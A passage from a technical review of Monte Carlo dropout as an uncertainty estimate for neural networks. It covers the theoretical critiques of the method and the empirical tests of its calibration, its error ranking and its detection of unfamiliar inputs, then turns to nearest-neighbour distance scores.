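The variance shrinks with more units and grows with a larger target, but it doesn't depend on the number of examples or the noise in them.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 units and 3,200 target values scattered around 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicted a variance of 0.050, and the trained networks gave 0.058 on mildly noisy data and 0.076 on much noisier data. At a rate of 0.5, the prediction was 0.199 and the results were 0.214 and 0.249. The dropout rate mattered far more than the noise. They attribute the differences between the predicted and measured variances to sampling. Unequal weights could also contribute, because the formula assumes equal weights, and unequal ones with the same total would produce a larger variance.

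They also trained a deeper ReLU-style network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 for every input. When the last layer had a bias, a trainable constant added to its output, training drove the network's weights to zero and the bias to 0.5. Dropout then had no effect on the output, so the spread vanished. Without the bias, the spread was positive and grew with the dropout rate. The data were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from whether the last layer had a bias.

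Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that for any network, loss and regulariser (such as weight decay), copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises an average over the examples, and duplicating all of them doesn't change the average. The researchers call the result somewhat contrived, since real data sets rarely grow by exact duplication. Still, a Bayesian who treats each copy as a new observation should become more certain.

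The proof keeps the regulariser fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's weight decay is supposed to shrink as N grows. Letting it shrink makes the one-weight model's variance rise slightly with more data, rather than fall, because weight decay pulls w below pȳ and weakening it makes w larger.

The objection concerns only the overall size of the spread as data accumulate. One network can still have a larger spread on some images than on others, and that ranking might be useful even if its scale is arbitrary. But the scale matters to anyone who wants to read a given spread as a specific amount of uncertainty. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which derives its own version of the Bayesian reading, warns that the dropout probability effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance, and suggests treating that probability as another unknown.

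### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall developed this remedy in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). Ordinary training adjusts a number by following the slope of the loss, but a unit that is either on or off has no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the on-off choice with values from the Concrete distribution, a continuous distribution that can closely approximate it. Training can then adjust the dropout rate along with the weights.

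When training can change the dropout rate, it balances two terms in the loss. The first, the divergence from the prior, contains the entropy of the dropout mask. The usual loss omits this entropy because it is constant when the rate is fixed. When the rate can change, the entropy favours greater randomness. It is 0.69 nats per unit at a rate of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.01. The second term, the likelihood, favours a low rate because dropping units usually makes the fit worse, and its weight grows with the number of examples. *Deep Learning in Wide-field Surveys* (2019) describes how large models with few data are pushed towards a rate of 0.5, and how the rate falls for both large and small models as the data increase.

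This answers the complaint that the spread cannot shrink, but it may not shrink at the right speed. In the one-weight model, suppose the measurements average 1, the noise variance is 1 and the prior is very wide. Minimising the objective over both w and the dropout rate r gives

r = 1 / (1 + e^(N/2)), with an output variance of r(1 − r)

The exact posterior variance is 1/N.

| Measurements | Learned dropout rate | Dropout variance | Exact posterior variance |
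|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

A learned dropout rate soon makes the variance far too small, whereas a fixed rate left it too large after many measurements. In a real layer, many units share one rate and their entropies add up, so the rate falls more slowly than in this example. But the example illustrates a reservation that Osband and colleagues express in a footnote. They accept that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but say there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how much error remains.

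*Concrete Dropout* reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models, and its method avoids a computationally intensive search over dropout rates. Many users still choose a fixed rate based on accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for example, a search over dropout rates and weight decay found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, and the researchers chose 12.5%. However, the most accurate rate may not necessarily produce the right amount of disagreement between passes.

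### An undefined divergence

Ghahramani also co-wrote one of the main theoretical critiques. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) pointed out that the KL divergence at the centre of the derivation is undefined for every choice of M, so there is nothing to minimise. A KL divergence is defined only if q gives zero probability to everything that the posterior gives zero probability to. Under a smooth bell curve, any single exact setting of the weights has zero probability, just as a random real number has no chance of being exactly 3. But dropout puts all its probability on such settings.

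Gal and Ghahramani used narrow bell curves to get around this. For a weight centred on zero, the divergence formula gives 1.8 when σ = 0.1 and about 75 when σ = 10⁻³³, which they mention as the rounding limit of a very precise computer format. The divergence grows without limit as σ approaches zero, but centring the curve on 1 instead of 0 adds 0.5 for either σ. The part that grows without limit is the same for all trained values, so discarding it doesn't change which weights are best.

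Hron and colleagues made this argument rigorous. They also considered a second repair, from Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, that restricts both the prior and q to a fine grid of values. They proved that, once a growing constant is subtracted, the two repairs lead to the same limit, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. Ordinary dropout training therefore minimises a well-defined quantity.

The quasi-KL divergence lacks some useful properties of the true KL divergence. Its minimum isn't always zero, so its value doesn't show how close q is to the posterior. It also doesn't provide the lower bound on log Z that the ordinary variational objective gives, which statisticians use to compare priors and noise levels. Without that bound, the comparison may favour whichever settings suit the approximation best. Hron and colleagues suggest this might explain why users usually have to choose the prior's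 settings by searching for the lowest error on held-out data.

They left open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a good approximation to the posterior. In one simple case, they approximated a two-dimensional bell curve with another confined to a straight line. The best line follows the direction of greatest variance, and the approximation matches the original's variance in that direction. If the original has variances of 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions, the approximation has variances of 4 and 0, so it omits all uncertainty in the second direction.

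A second objection in the same paper applies only to Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by bell-curve noise instead of switching them off. Kingma, Salimans and Welling gave this variant a Bayesian reading in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015). Their prior for a weight w is proportional to 1/|w|, which integrates to infinity near zero. Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior then generally integrates to infinity too, so it isn't a probability distribution. Cutting off the ends of the prior doesn't fix this, because the result depends on where the cuts are. They suggest treating the method as ordinary fitting with a penalty, which could still work well in practice. On-off dropout with a bell-curve prior does not have this fault.

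### Thinned networks in place of a posterior

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, accept that dropout fits within the variational framework but conclude that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". Their main concern is where q puts its probability. Suppose a model has two weights with trained values 3 and 2, each with its own mask. Ignoring rescaling, dropout can produce only (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), each with probability one quarter at a dropout rate of 0.5. After many measurements, the true posterior might be a single narrow peak near (3, 2), with practically no probability at (0, 0).

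Every model with dropout has separate clusters in its dropout distribution, so the clusters are not evidence that the data support several explanations. Training can move the point (3, 2), but the other three points are always the origin and that point's projections onto the axes, so dropout cannot match a posterior with two peaks elsewhere.

Le Folgoc and colleagues tested this on a regression problem simple enough to solve exactly. The true function was a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps, and the amount of noise in the data was known. Dropout gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None was the true one, so dropout assigned the true function zero probability. The divergence of the exact posterior from the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for independent bell curves and 0.8 for the most flexible bell-curve approximation, which allowed correlations between the weights.

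Requiring nonzero probability for the exact truth is a severe standard that any finite set of networks fails, even an ensemble of separately trained networks that are all close to the truth. The divergence is infinite for the same reason, so neither result shows how bad the predictions are. The location of the 1,024 functions is stronger evidence because it depends on the design of dropout rather than on what the data leave uncertain.

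The paper also gives an interpretation of dropout in which the model has an on-off switch for each weight, with a prior probability of being on. Bayesian inference would update the switches' probabilities using the training data. If two patterns of switches were equally probable beforehand, and one made the training labels a thousand times more probable than the other did, that pattern would end up a thousand times more probable. MC dropout fits the weights to the data but samples the switches from their prior, so it keeps drawing both patterns equally often.

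Gal and Ghahramani had proposed wider bell curves and mixtures with more components as future improvements. Le Folgoc and colleagues provide software for fitting correlated bell curves and mixtures of them. These take more computation and care to train.

A better reply is that users care about predictions, not weights. Different weights can compute the same function (swapping two hidden units, for instance, doesn't change the output), so a poor match to the posterior over weights might still give reasonable predictions. The regression test used a linear model with ten weights, so it has little bearing on whether this happens in large networks. But the reply needs evidence about predictions, which the variational derivation doesn't provide. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) says that dropout can fail to reproduce even the full range of predictions, particularly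 far from the training data or where the uncertainty has a complicated structure.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Foong and colleagues (2020) studied what uncertainty such approximations can express between clusters of data. If all the training inputs lie near −1 and 1, many functions may fit both groups but differ in the middle, so a good posterior should often be less certain there.

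A network with one hidden ReLU layer and dropout only on its hidden units cannot show this pattern. As with the gap between two class scores, the variance of its output is the sum of the units' squared contributions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the dropout rate. Each contribution is zero on one side of some point and linear on the other, so its square is flat and then curves upwards, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so between any two inputs the variance cannot rise above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. If the variance is 0.1 at −1 and 0.2 at 1, it can be at most 0.15 at 0.

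This limit holds for any weights, any amount of data and any dropout rate, so learning the rate doesn't remove it. But it does depend on the network being shallow. In a deeper network, a unit in a later layer can combine earlier units so that its activation peaks in the gap, and dropping that unit then produces the most variation there. A deep image classifier can therefore be less certain between clusters, but the derivation doesn't ensure that training will make it so.

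### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Some of these disputes disappear if MC dropout is treated as a way to get many related networks by training only one. The passes then do not need to represent a posterior, as long as their average predicts well and they disagree more where the network is likely to be wrong.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) treats dropout as an implicit form of bootstrapping, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and uses the differences between them to measure uncertainty. On this account, removing weights also removes some of what the network learned from the data. The paper argues that unfamiliar inputs rely on a broader set of weights and are therefore more sensitive to losing some of them. But it acknowledges that dropping units after training doesn't perfectly reproduce training on different subsets of the data.

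Models trained on separate resamples are each fitted to their own data, and their predictions tend to agree as the data increase. Thinned networks come from the same trained weights, and at a fixed dropout rate the differences between their predictions need not shrink with more data.

Osband and colleagues train an ensemble of separate networks, each on its own noisy copy of the data. They add a fixed random function to each network's output, which keeps the networks' predictions different where there are no data. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, where the exact posterior is known, they proved that each trained model is an exact sample from it. MC dropout takes less computation to train, but it has no comparable guarantee even in the one-weight model.

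## What the mean and spread track in tests

Researchers can test MC dropout on inputs whose correct answers they know, without deciding whether it is Bayesian. They can check whether the spread grows where training data are missing, whether it is larger for wrong predictions, or whether the mean matches how often the network is right. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### The 2016 experiments

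Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers on part of a record of about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then tested their predictions well past the end of the training data. Carbon dioxide rises and falls with the seasons, but none of the models continued the cycle. With dropout switched off, a five-layer ReLU network predicted a value of 0 (on a rescaled axis) for one distant point, which was clearly wrong, and nothing in the output indicated that it was uncertain. With dropout left on for 1,000 passes, the mean was still wrong, but the spread grew with distance from the data, as did the uncertainty of a Gaussian process fitted to the same record.

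When Gal and Ghahramani replaced ReLU with TanH, a function that levels off at −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded. It was small enough that they drew eight standard deviations on either side of the mean to make it visible, compared with two for ReLU. The data and procedure were the same, so the difference came from the activation function. They weren't surprised, given the activation function's role in the link they drew between dropout and Gaussian processes.

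Gal and Ghahramani's best-known classification example is a handwritten 1 that is rotated a little further in each of twelve pictures. They ran each picture 100 times through a small convolutional network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The network labelled the first five pictures "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the pictures it labelled "5", the scores of the leading classes overlapped across passes and the softmax outputs varied widely, so a single pass could have given "5" a high or low probability depending on the dropout mask. They suggest asking a person to label such an image.

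Twelve pictures of the same rotating 1 illustrate how the spread can reveal an unreliable label that a single softmax output would hide. But the five pictures labelled 7 were errors too, and a test on one digit can't show how often a wide spread accompanies an error.

The same paper reports tests on ten regression data sets, scored by predictive log-likelihood, which is higher when the predictions are accurate and the stated uncertainty fits the size of the errors. On a set of 506 Boston house prices, the score was −2.46 with a little dropout and −2.59 without it. That difference makes the true prices about 14% more probable on average. The typical error also fell, from 3.07 to 2.97, so part of the gain came from a better mean. Because the log-likelihood combines accuracy with the fit of the uncertainty, a higher value doesn't show that the spread was larger for the houses with larger errors.

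### A gap in the training data

A more direct test is to leave a gap in the training data and see whether the spread rises inside it. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) did this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* with a known function, a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points from either side of a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by simulation, a slow method that should approach the true posterior if run long enough.

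All three methods came closer to the true function with more training points. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow 95% intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the outermost points. The dropout network's interval had nearly the same width everywhere. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened this interval by about the same amount inside and outside the gap.

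The researchers then tested the models on a function of two inputs that oscillates rapidly inside a circle, with all the training points outside it. The Gaussian process became less certain inside the circle. The dropout network made large errors there, but its spread stayed the same. The network had 10,000 training points, compared with 500 for the Gaussian process, because it needed more to fit the data about equally well, but the extra points contained no information about the oscillations.

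Retraining the one-input network from different random starting weights changed the fitted curve, but its spread stayed flat. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the passes of several such networks, the combined interval looked more like those of the two Bayesian benchmarks. It widened in the gap and beyond the data, because the networks' curves differed most where no points constrained them. Pooling networks trained without dropout gave an even closer match. The variation that reflected missing data therefore came mainly from retraining rather than from the dropout masks.

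These tests used small networks, invented functions and a single dropout rate. The sampled network also used TanH units while the dropout network used ReLU, so the two differed in more than their method of estimating uncertainty. Djupskås and colleagues say further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. But a gap in one-dimensional data is about the simplest case of missing knowledge, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty should detect it.

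### Activation size, distance and gaps

The carbon dioxide result and the gap result can both be true if the spread mainly follows the size of the network's activations, though neither paper tests this explanation. Suppose, for example, that two ReLU units contribute 3x and −2x to the output for positive inputs x, so that the network predicts x. With a dropout rate of 0.1 on these units, the variance is 0.1/0.9 × (9x² + 4x²), which gives a spread of about 1.2x, or 1.2 at x = 1 and 12 at x = 10. At x = 0.5 the spread is only 0.6, even if the training set has many points near 1 and none near 0.5.

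In real ReLU networks, activations eventually change at constant rates as the input moves away from the data in a straight line, so the spread usually grows roughly in proportion to distance. TanH activations cannot exceed 1, which limits the spread. Inputs in a gap in the training data, however, lie between familiar inputs and needn't produce larger activations than those inputs do. In the one-input test, the gap was centred on zero, so the inputs inside it were closer to zero than any in the training set.

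The flat spread beyond the outermost training points is harder to explain, since the carbon dioxide result suggests it should grow there. One likely reason is that the test inputs all lay between −1.3 and 1.3. In the two-unit example, moving from 1 to 1.3 increases the spread by only 30%. The 2016 networks were also deeper and wider, which may have amplified the growth. Training both kinds of network on both tasks and recording the activations along with the spread would settle the question.

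For classifiers, a growing spread in the scores doesn't guarantee a growing spread in the probabilities. A thinned ReLU network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to it unless the mask removes so many units that the classes get identical slopes. Far enough out in almost any direction, each pass gives some class a probability close to 1. Whether the passes choose the same class depends on the size of the mean gap between the scores relative to its standard deviation.

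Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits follows a bell curve across passes, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. For an input ten times farther from the training data, both numbers might be ten times larger, 40 and 10. Only about 3 passes in 100,000 would then favour the other class, so nearly every pass would return a probability of almost exactly 1, and the spread would be close to zero. If the mean gap had started at 1, about 16% of passes would favour the other class at any distance. As the distance grew, the mean probability would approach 0.84 and the spread would approach 0.37. No image can be arbitrarily far from the data, but the example shows that unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine the spread of a softmax probability.

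### Dropout rate

With fixed weights, a higher dropout rate makes the scores vary more, but training can counteract this. Dropping a unit that contributes a lot to the output causes a large error, so training at a higher rate more strongly favors weights that spread the contributions across many units. This may be why Gal and Ghahramani found that TanH networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training but almost indistinguishable spreads by the end. They took this convergence as a sign that both networks were approaching the same Gaussian process.

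Verdoja and Kyrki's single-layer networks showed no such convergence. On mildly noisy data, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 made the variance nearly four times as large, about as expected if training didn't compensate for the change. Their formula assumes that the units already share the output equally, in which case training could do little to reduce the variance further.

Training therefore offsets the dropout rate more in some networks than in others. A user can check this by training the same network at two or three rates and comparing the spreads on the same inputs. If the rate changes the ranking of the inputs by spread as well as the size of the spread, a conclusion drawn at one rate may not hold at another.

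### Ranking likely errors

Many users only need the uncertainty score to rank predictions correctly. For example, a hospital could accept the network's most certain diagnoses and refer the others to a doctor, whether the scores ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 0.001.

Toure and Stephens (2026) tested this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, using photographs of the retina from people with and without diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They sorted 39,970 photographs into four grades, two of which need treatment, and held back 7,948 for testing. One network used MC dropout with a rate of 0.3 before the final layer and 30 passes per photograph. Another was a variational Bayesian network, which learns a bell curve for each of its weights or for the factors it builds them from.

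For each uncertainty score, they simulated keeping only the network's most certain predictions and referring the rest. Among the kept photographs of patients who needed treatment, they calculated the fraction that the network had given a grade that doesn't require it. They then averaged this fraction over every possible share of kept photographs. A lower average is better.

| Score used to decide which photographs to refer | MC dropout | Variational network |
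|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.249 | 0.604 |
| One minus the highest mean probability | 0.268 | 0.639 |
| Sum of the variances over the four classes | 0.364 | 0.457 |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.436 |

Entropy and the highest mean probability depend only on the average of the passes, while the variances and mutual information measure how much the passes differ. Under dropout, both scores based on the average did better than both scores based on differences between passes. For the variational network, the order reversed. The networks differ in training as well as in how they produce their passes, so comparisons within a column are the safest.

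The dropout network kept 80% of the photographs and referred the rest. Among the kept cases that needed treatment, it missed 29% when entropy was used to choose referrals and 46% when mutual information was used. Overall accuracy on the kept photographs was similar, at 87.1% and 86.4%, because about 70% of the photographs show healthy eyes and accuracy mostly reflects those. A score can therefore rank errors well overall and still leave many missed cases that need treatment unreferred.

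Toure and Stephens suggest that dropout approximates the posterior only coarsely. Entropy helps make up for this because it also includes the ambiguity of the photograph, but mutual information subtracts that ambiguity. The position of the dropout layer probably contributed, since every pass used the same latent representation of the photograph.

The disagreement between dropout passes did contain some useful information. The best overall result under dropout, 0.197, came from a score that Toure and Stephens designed to detect when passes shift probability between grades that need treatment and grades that don't. The user must decide beforehand which confusions are dangerous, and with 80% of photographs kept, plain entropy still missed slightly fewer serious cases than this score. The test suggests that when a study reports only a mean and a standard deviation, the mean should get more weight,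 at least when dropout comes just before the last layer.

### Noise in the training labels

If the spread measures epistemic uncertainty, noise that more data cannot remove should not change it much. Toure and Stephens checked this by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with random ones. They divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in the average entropy of single passes, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means the noise did not change mutual information, and a ratio of 1 means both changed by the same percentage.

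The ratio for MC dropout averaged 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for their best variational network. They treat anything above 0.3 as serious contamination, so dropout did reasonably well. A ratio slightly above 0 may not be a fault, since wrong labels give the network less to learn from and should somewhat increase its uncertainty about the right model.

The ratio rose sharply when they froze a network trained on other pictures and trained only a new final part. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it was between 0.74 and 1.83 for a type of variational model whose ratio had stayed at or below 0.04 when they trained the whole network. They found that none of their methods, including dropout, could compensate for a frozen network. Many image studies start from a network trained elsewhere, so dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts may not mean much in those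 studies.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.80 should be correct. Calibration is independent of how well confidence ranks correct labels above wrong ones. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every label a probability of 0.70 is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which labels are wrong. For MC dropout, calibration tests the predictive mean, not the spread.

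Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy. Researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) used it on a network that classifies galaxies into nine shapes. With ordinary softmax training, the error was 0.0095. It fell to 0.0026 when they trained the network to score each class by the distance between an image's latent representation and a learned centre for that class. It rose to 0.0033 when they added MC dropout with 50 passes to this version.

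Prakash and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that dropout further improves calibration. Both new versions were better calibrated than the ordinary network, and the one without dropout had the lower error. The difference of 0.0007 is close to the variation of 0.0005 reported for the dropout version, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't test dropout with ordinary softmax training, so dropout's own effect on calibration is unknown.

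Calibration also depends on the network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) ran MC dropout with 50 passes on two classifiers of clothing pictures. The larger one, a version of VGG16 with about 90 million trainable weights, was more accurate but markedly overconfident. The smaller one, GoogLeNet, with about 6 million, gave better-calibrated estimates. The larger network had learned its training images almost perfectly, while its accuracy on new ones stayed near 93%. A network that fits its training images this closely tends to separate the class scores widely, and removing some units may not bring them close enough to lower the top class's probability much.

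Averaging over passes didn't improve accuracy either. Ruijs and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 92.6% to 92.3% for the larger network and from 88.2% to 87.5% for the smaller one (mean of five training runs). Averaging did reduce the error in the 2016 regression tests. The benefit of using the predictive mean instead of a single pass varies, and a user can measure it on held-out images.

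Held-out data can also correct poor calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend starting with temperature scaling, which takes little computation. It divides all the class scores by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out examples. The most probable class stays the same. Conformal prediction instead uses held-out errors to choose a range or a set of labels that contains the correct answer at a rate the user specifies. Ruijs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Khurjekar and Gerstoft on estimating the direction a signal comes from, in which conformal intervals consistently reached the specified rate and MC dropout intervals did not. Both corrections rely on new inputs resembling the held-out ones, so they can fail on unfamiliar inputs, where users often most want a warning.

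### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can also belong to none of the classes the network has learned, so no label is correct and the uncertainty score should be high. Researchers usually measure how well the score detects such inputs by the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. This probability is 0.5 if the score is useless and 1 if it is perfect.

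Toure and Stephens trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. Mutual information scored 0.724, compared with 0.665 for a score based on the highest class probability. When a network trained on adults' hospital records was tested on newborns' records, the figures were 0.802 and 0.688. These networks were variational and didn't use MC dropout. Mutual information had also done better than entropy for the variational network in the retina test, so the results don't show that it would be the better choice with dropout.

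For any uncertainty score, a large difference between two group averages doesn't show that the score can identify individual unfamiliar images, because a minority of very uncertain images can produce the difference. Average mutual information was 5.9 times as high for the characters as for the clothing, but when one character and one piece of clothing are picked at random, the clothing has the higher score more than a quarter of the time.

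Results for dropout are mixed. In the test with a circular hole, the spread did not indicate that the network had never seen inputs from inside the hole. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that MC dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because its thinned networks all stay close to one solution and their predictions are highly correlated. But Ruijs and colleagues report that in a 2022 study of soil measurements by Padarian and colleagues, dropout's intervals on soils unlike the training data were much wider and more reliable than those from bootstrapping. Dropout's spread can therefore respond to unfamiliar inputs, but users can't assume that it will without testing it on the kind of inputs that matter to them.

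The galaxy study included such a test, using merging and irregular galaxies absent from training. Prakash and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar galaxies and measured the share of unfamiliar ones it rejected. Switching from ordinary softmax training to the distance-based version raised that share by nearly 90% in relative terms. They report that adding MC dropout preserved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar galaxies. The main improvement came from measuring distance in the latent representation, which other detectors also do.

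### Separately trained networks and dataset shift

New images often show the same classes as the training data under different conditions, such as another camera or more blur. This is called dataset shift, and it has been the main setting for comparing MC dropout with deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks (often five).

Gillis and Trappenberg trace deep ensembles to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They also cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that MC dropout generally did worse than deep ensembles under dataset shift, especially at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues offered an explanation in 2020. Networks that start from different random weights end up at distinct solutions that all fit the training data but can differ elsewhere. Dropout masks vary a single solution, so the passes share most of its mistakes.

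The pooled networks of Djupskås and colleagues show the same effect on a small scale, since retraining made the predictions differ in the gap and changing the mask did not. The retina study compares dropout with an ensemble of five networks, but its test photographs came from the same three collections as the training data, so it doesn't measure performance under shift. With mutual information as the score, the ensemble got 0.354 and dropout got 0.425 (lower is better). With the score designed for dangerous confusions, dropout was slightly better on average, at 0.197 compared with 0.223 for the ensemble. But when the networks kept 80% of the photographs, the ensemble missed 24% of the serious cases among them and dropout missed 32%.

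That ensemble was also less varied than most. Toure and Stephens started all five members from the same partly trained network, so the members differed mainly in their final layers. Training them fully separately might have produced more useful disagreement, but it would have taken more computation.

Some of the reported advantage of ensembles may come from calibration rather than from better estimates of the uncertainty the data leave. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Rahaman and Thiery showing that the advantage narrows once each member is properly calibrated. Ashukha and colleagues also found that, on data like the training set, common measures overstate the benefit of ensembles unless researchers control for calibration. A fair comparison would therefore apply temperature scaling to both the dropout network and the ensemble, using the same held-out images, before testing either on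 shifted data.

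## Distance to the nearest training image

Kenny and Keane also scored their counterfactual images by distance to the nearest training image, or NN distance. This score compares a new image directly with the training images, which MC dropout uses only to train the network. The result depends heavily on how the user measures distance.

### Representation, norm and neighbours

The user picks a representation φ, which turns each image into a list of numbers. These can be the pixel values or the activations of an inner layer. A norm then reduces the difference between two lists to a single number. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For N training images, x₁ to x_N,

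NN distance(x) = the smallest of ‖φ(x) − φ(x₁)‖, …, ‖φ(x) − φ(x_N)‖

Suppose a layer has two units, a new image produces the activations (1, 2), and three training images produce (2, 2), (1, 5) and (4, 6). The new image's distances to them are 1, 3 and 5, so the NN distance is 1.

Some methods instead use the distance to the k-th closest training image, which would be 3 here for k = 2. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to individual odd training images. If a set of digits contains one photograph of a boot by mistake, another image of a boot may have a small distance with k = 1 but a large one with k = 10.

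The k-th distance, r_k, also gives a rough estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around an image:

density ≈ k / (N × volume of a ball of radius r_k)

In a space with m dimensions, doubling r_k, the distance from an image to its k-th nearest training image, divides the estimated density of training images by 2ᵐ. An image with a small r_k therefore lies where training images are common.

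### A shifted digit

Pixels are the simplest representation, but a small movement can produce a large distance between two images. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white vertical stroke, two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, where white pixels have a value of 1 and black pixels 0. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right turns 40 white pixels black and 40 black pixels white, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √80, or 8.9. A completely black image differs from the original in 40 pixels, so its distance is √40, or 6.3. By this measure, the blank image is more like the original 1 than the shifted 1 is. Adding up absolute differences instead of squaring them gives distances of 80 and 40, so the blank image is still closer.

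Pixel distance also favours blur. If the training set contains both the original stroke and the shifted one, a clean white stroke halfway between them is 6.3 away from each, while a grey bar that covers both positions at half brightness is 4.5 away. People would probably find the clean stroke more convincing, yet the grey bar has the smaller NN distance.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, list properties that any measure of synthetic data should have. One is that it should not change under transformations that preserve the quality of the data, such as small shifts and rotations of an image, but pixel distance does change under these.

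### What an inner layer keeps and discards

A convolutional layer detects the same local patterns at every position, and many classifiers later average each pattern's activation over the whole image. A vertical stroke then produces nearly the same average wherever it is, so the original and shifted 1 can have almost identical latent representations.

Training adjusts the layers to separate the classes, and the usual loss doesn't require them to preserve details that don't help with this. For example, a digit classifier can discard a stray dot beside a 4 if the dot never changes the label.

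A layer with fewer units than the image has pixels inevitably loses some information about the image. For example, a layer of 128 units that takes in 784 pixels computes 128 weighted sums, and at least 656 independent patterns of pixel change leave all of those sums unchanged. The activations are then unchanged too, so the original and changed images have the same latent representation, and the latent distance between them is zero.

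Ray took activations from two depths of his 18-layer classifier because the earlier layer records texture and colour, while the later one records what kind of object is in the picture. When he removed the earlier layer from his detector of unfamiliar images, the probability that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one fell from 0.937 to 0.927. For photographs of house numbers, it fell further, from 0.916 to 0.899. Both drops are only slightly larger than the standard deviation he found when he retrained the full detector from different random starts, so they are weak evidence that the earlier layer helps. But the idea matters for generated images, which often have faults of texture that the last layers may have averaged away.

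### Nearest neighbours in deep features

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turned the k-th distance into a detector. They take the activations just before the output and divide them by their own length, so that every image has a representation of length 1:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest representation in the training set. The user sets a distance threshold that most familiar images fall within, usually 95% of them, and rejects anything farther away. Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar images.

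Dividing each activation vector by its length matters because familiar images tend to produce larger activations, and large activations can be far apart. Suppose two training images produce (12, 0) and (4, 0). A familiar image that produces (12, 5) is 5 away from the nearest training image, while an unfamiliar one that produces (2, 3) is only 3.6 away. After division, the distances are 0.39 and 0.94, so the unfamiliar image is farther away. For a network trained on ImageNet, this step reduced by 61 percentage points the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted.

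With an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58% for the highest softmax probability. The figure fell to 11% after contrastive training, which pulls the latent representations of images in the same class together. On ImageNet, the results varied more with the kind of unfamiliar image. With ordinary training, the detector accepted 11% of pictures of textures but 78% of pictures of places, slightly worse than the 74% for softmax probability.

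On ImageNet, the search added only about 3 milliseconds to a 7-millisecond forward pass, and a random 1% of the training images worked almost as well as the full set.

### Distances compared with other distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distance to check a classifier's label. Their trust score is

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

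The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training image. Before measuring it, the user can discard the training images in the sparsest parts of each class, since these images may be outliers.

If a classifier labels an image "4", and the closest 4 is 2 away and the closest 9 is 3 away, the trust score is 1.5. If the classifier had chosen "9", the score would be 0.67. A score below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one. But an image 20 away from the closest 4 and 30 away from the closest 9 also scores 1.5, so a high trust score supports the label but doesn't show that the image is close to any training data.

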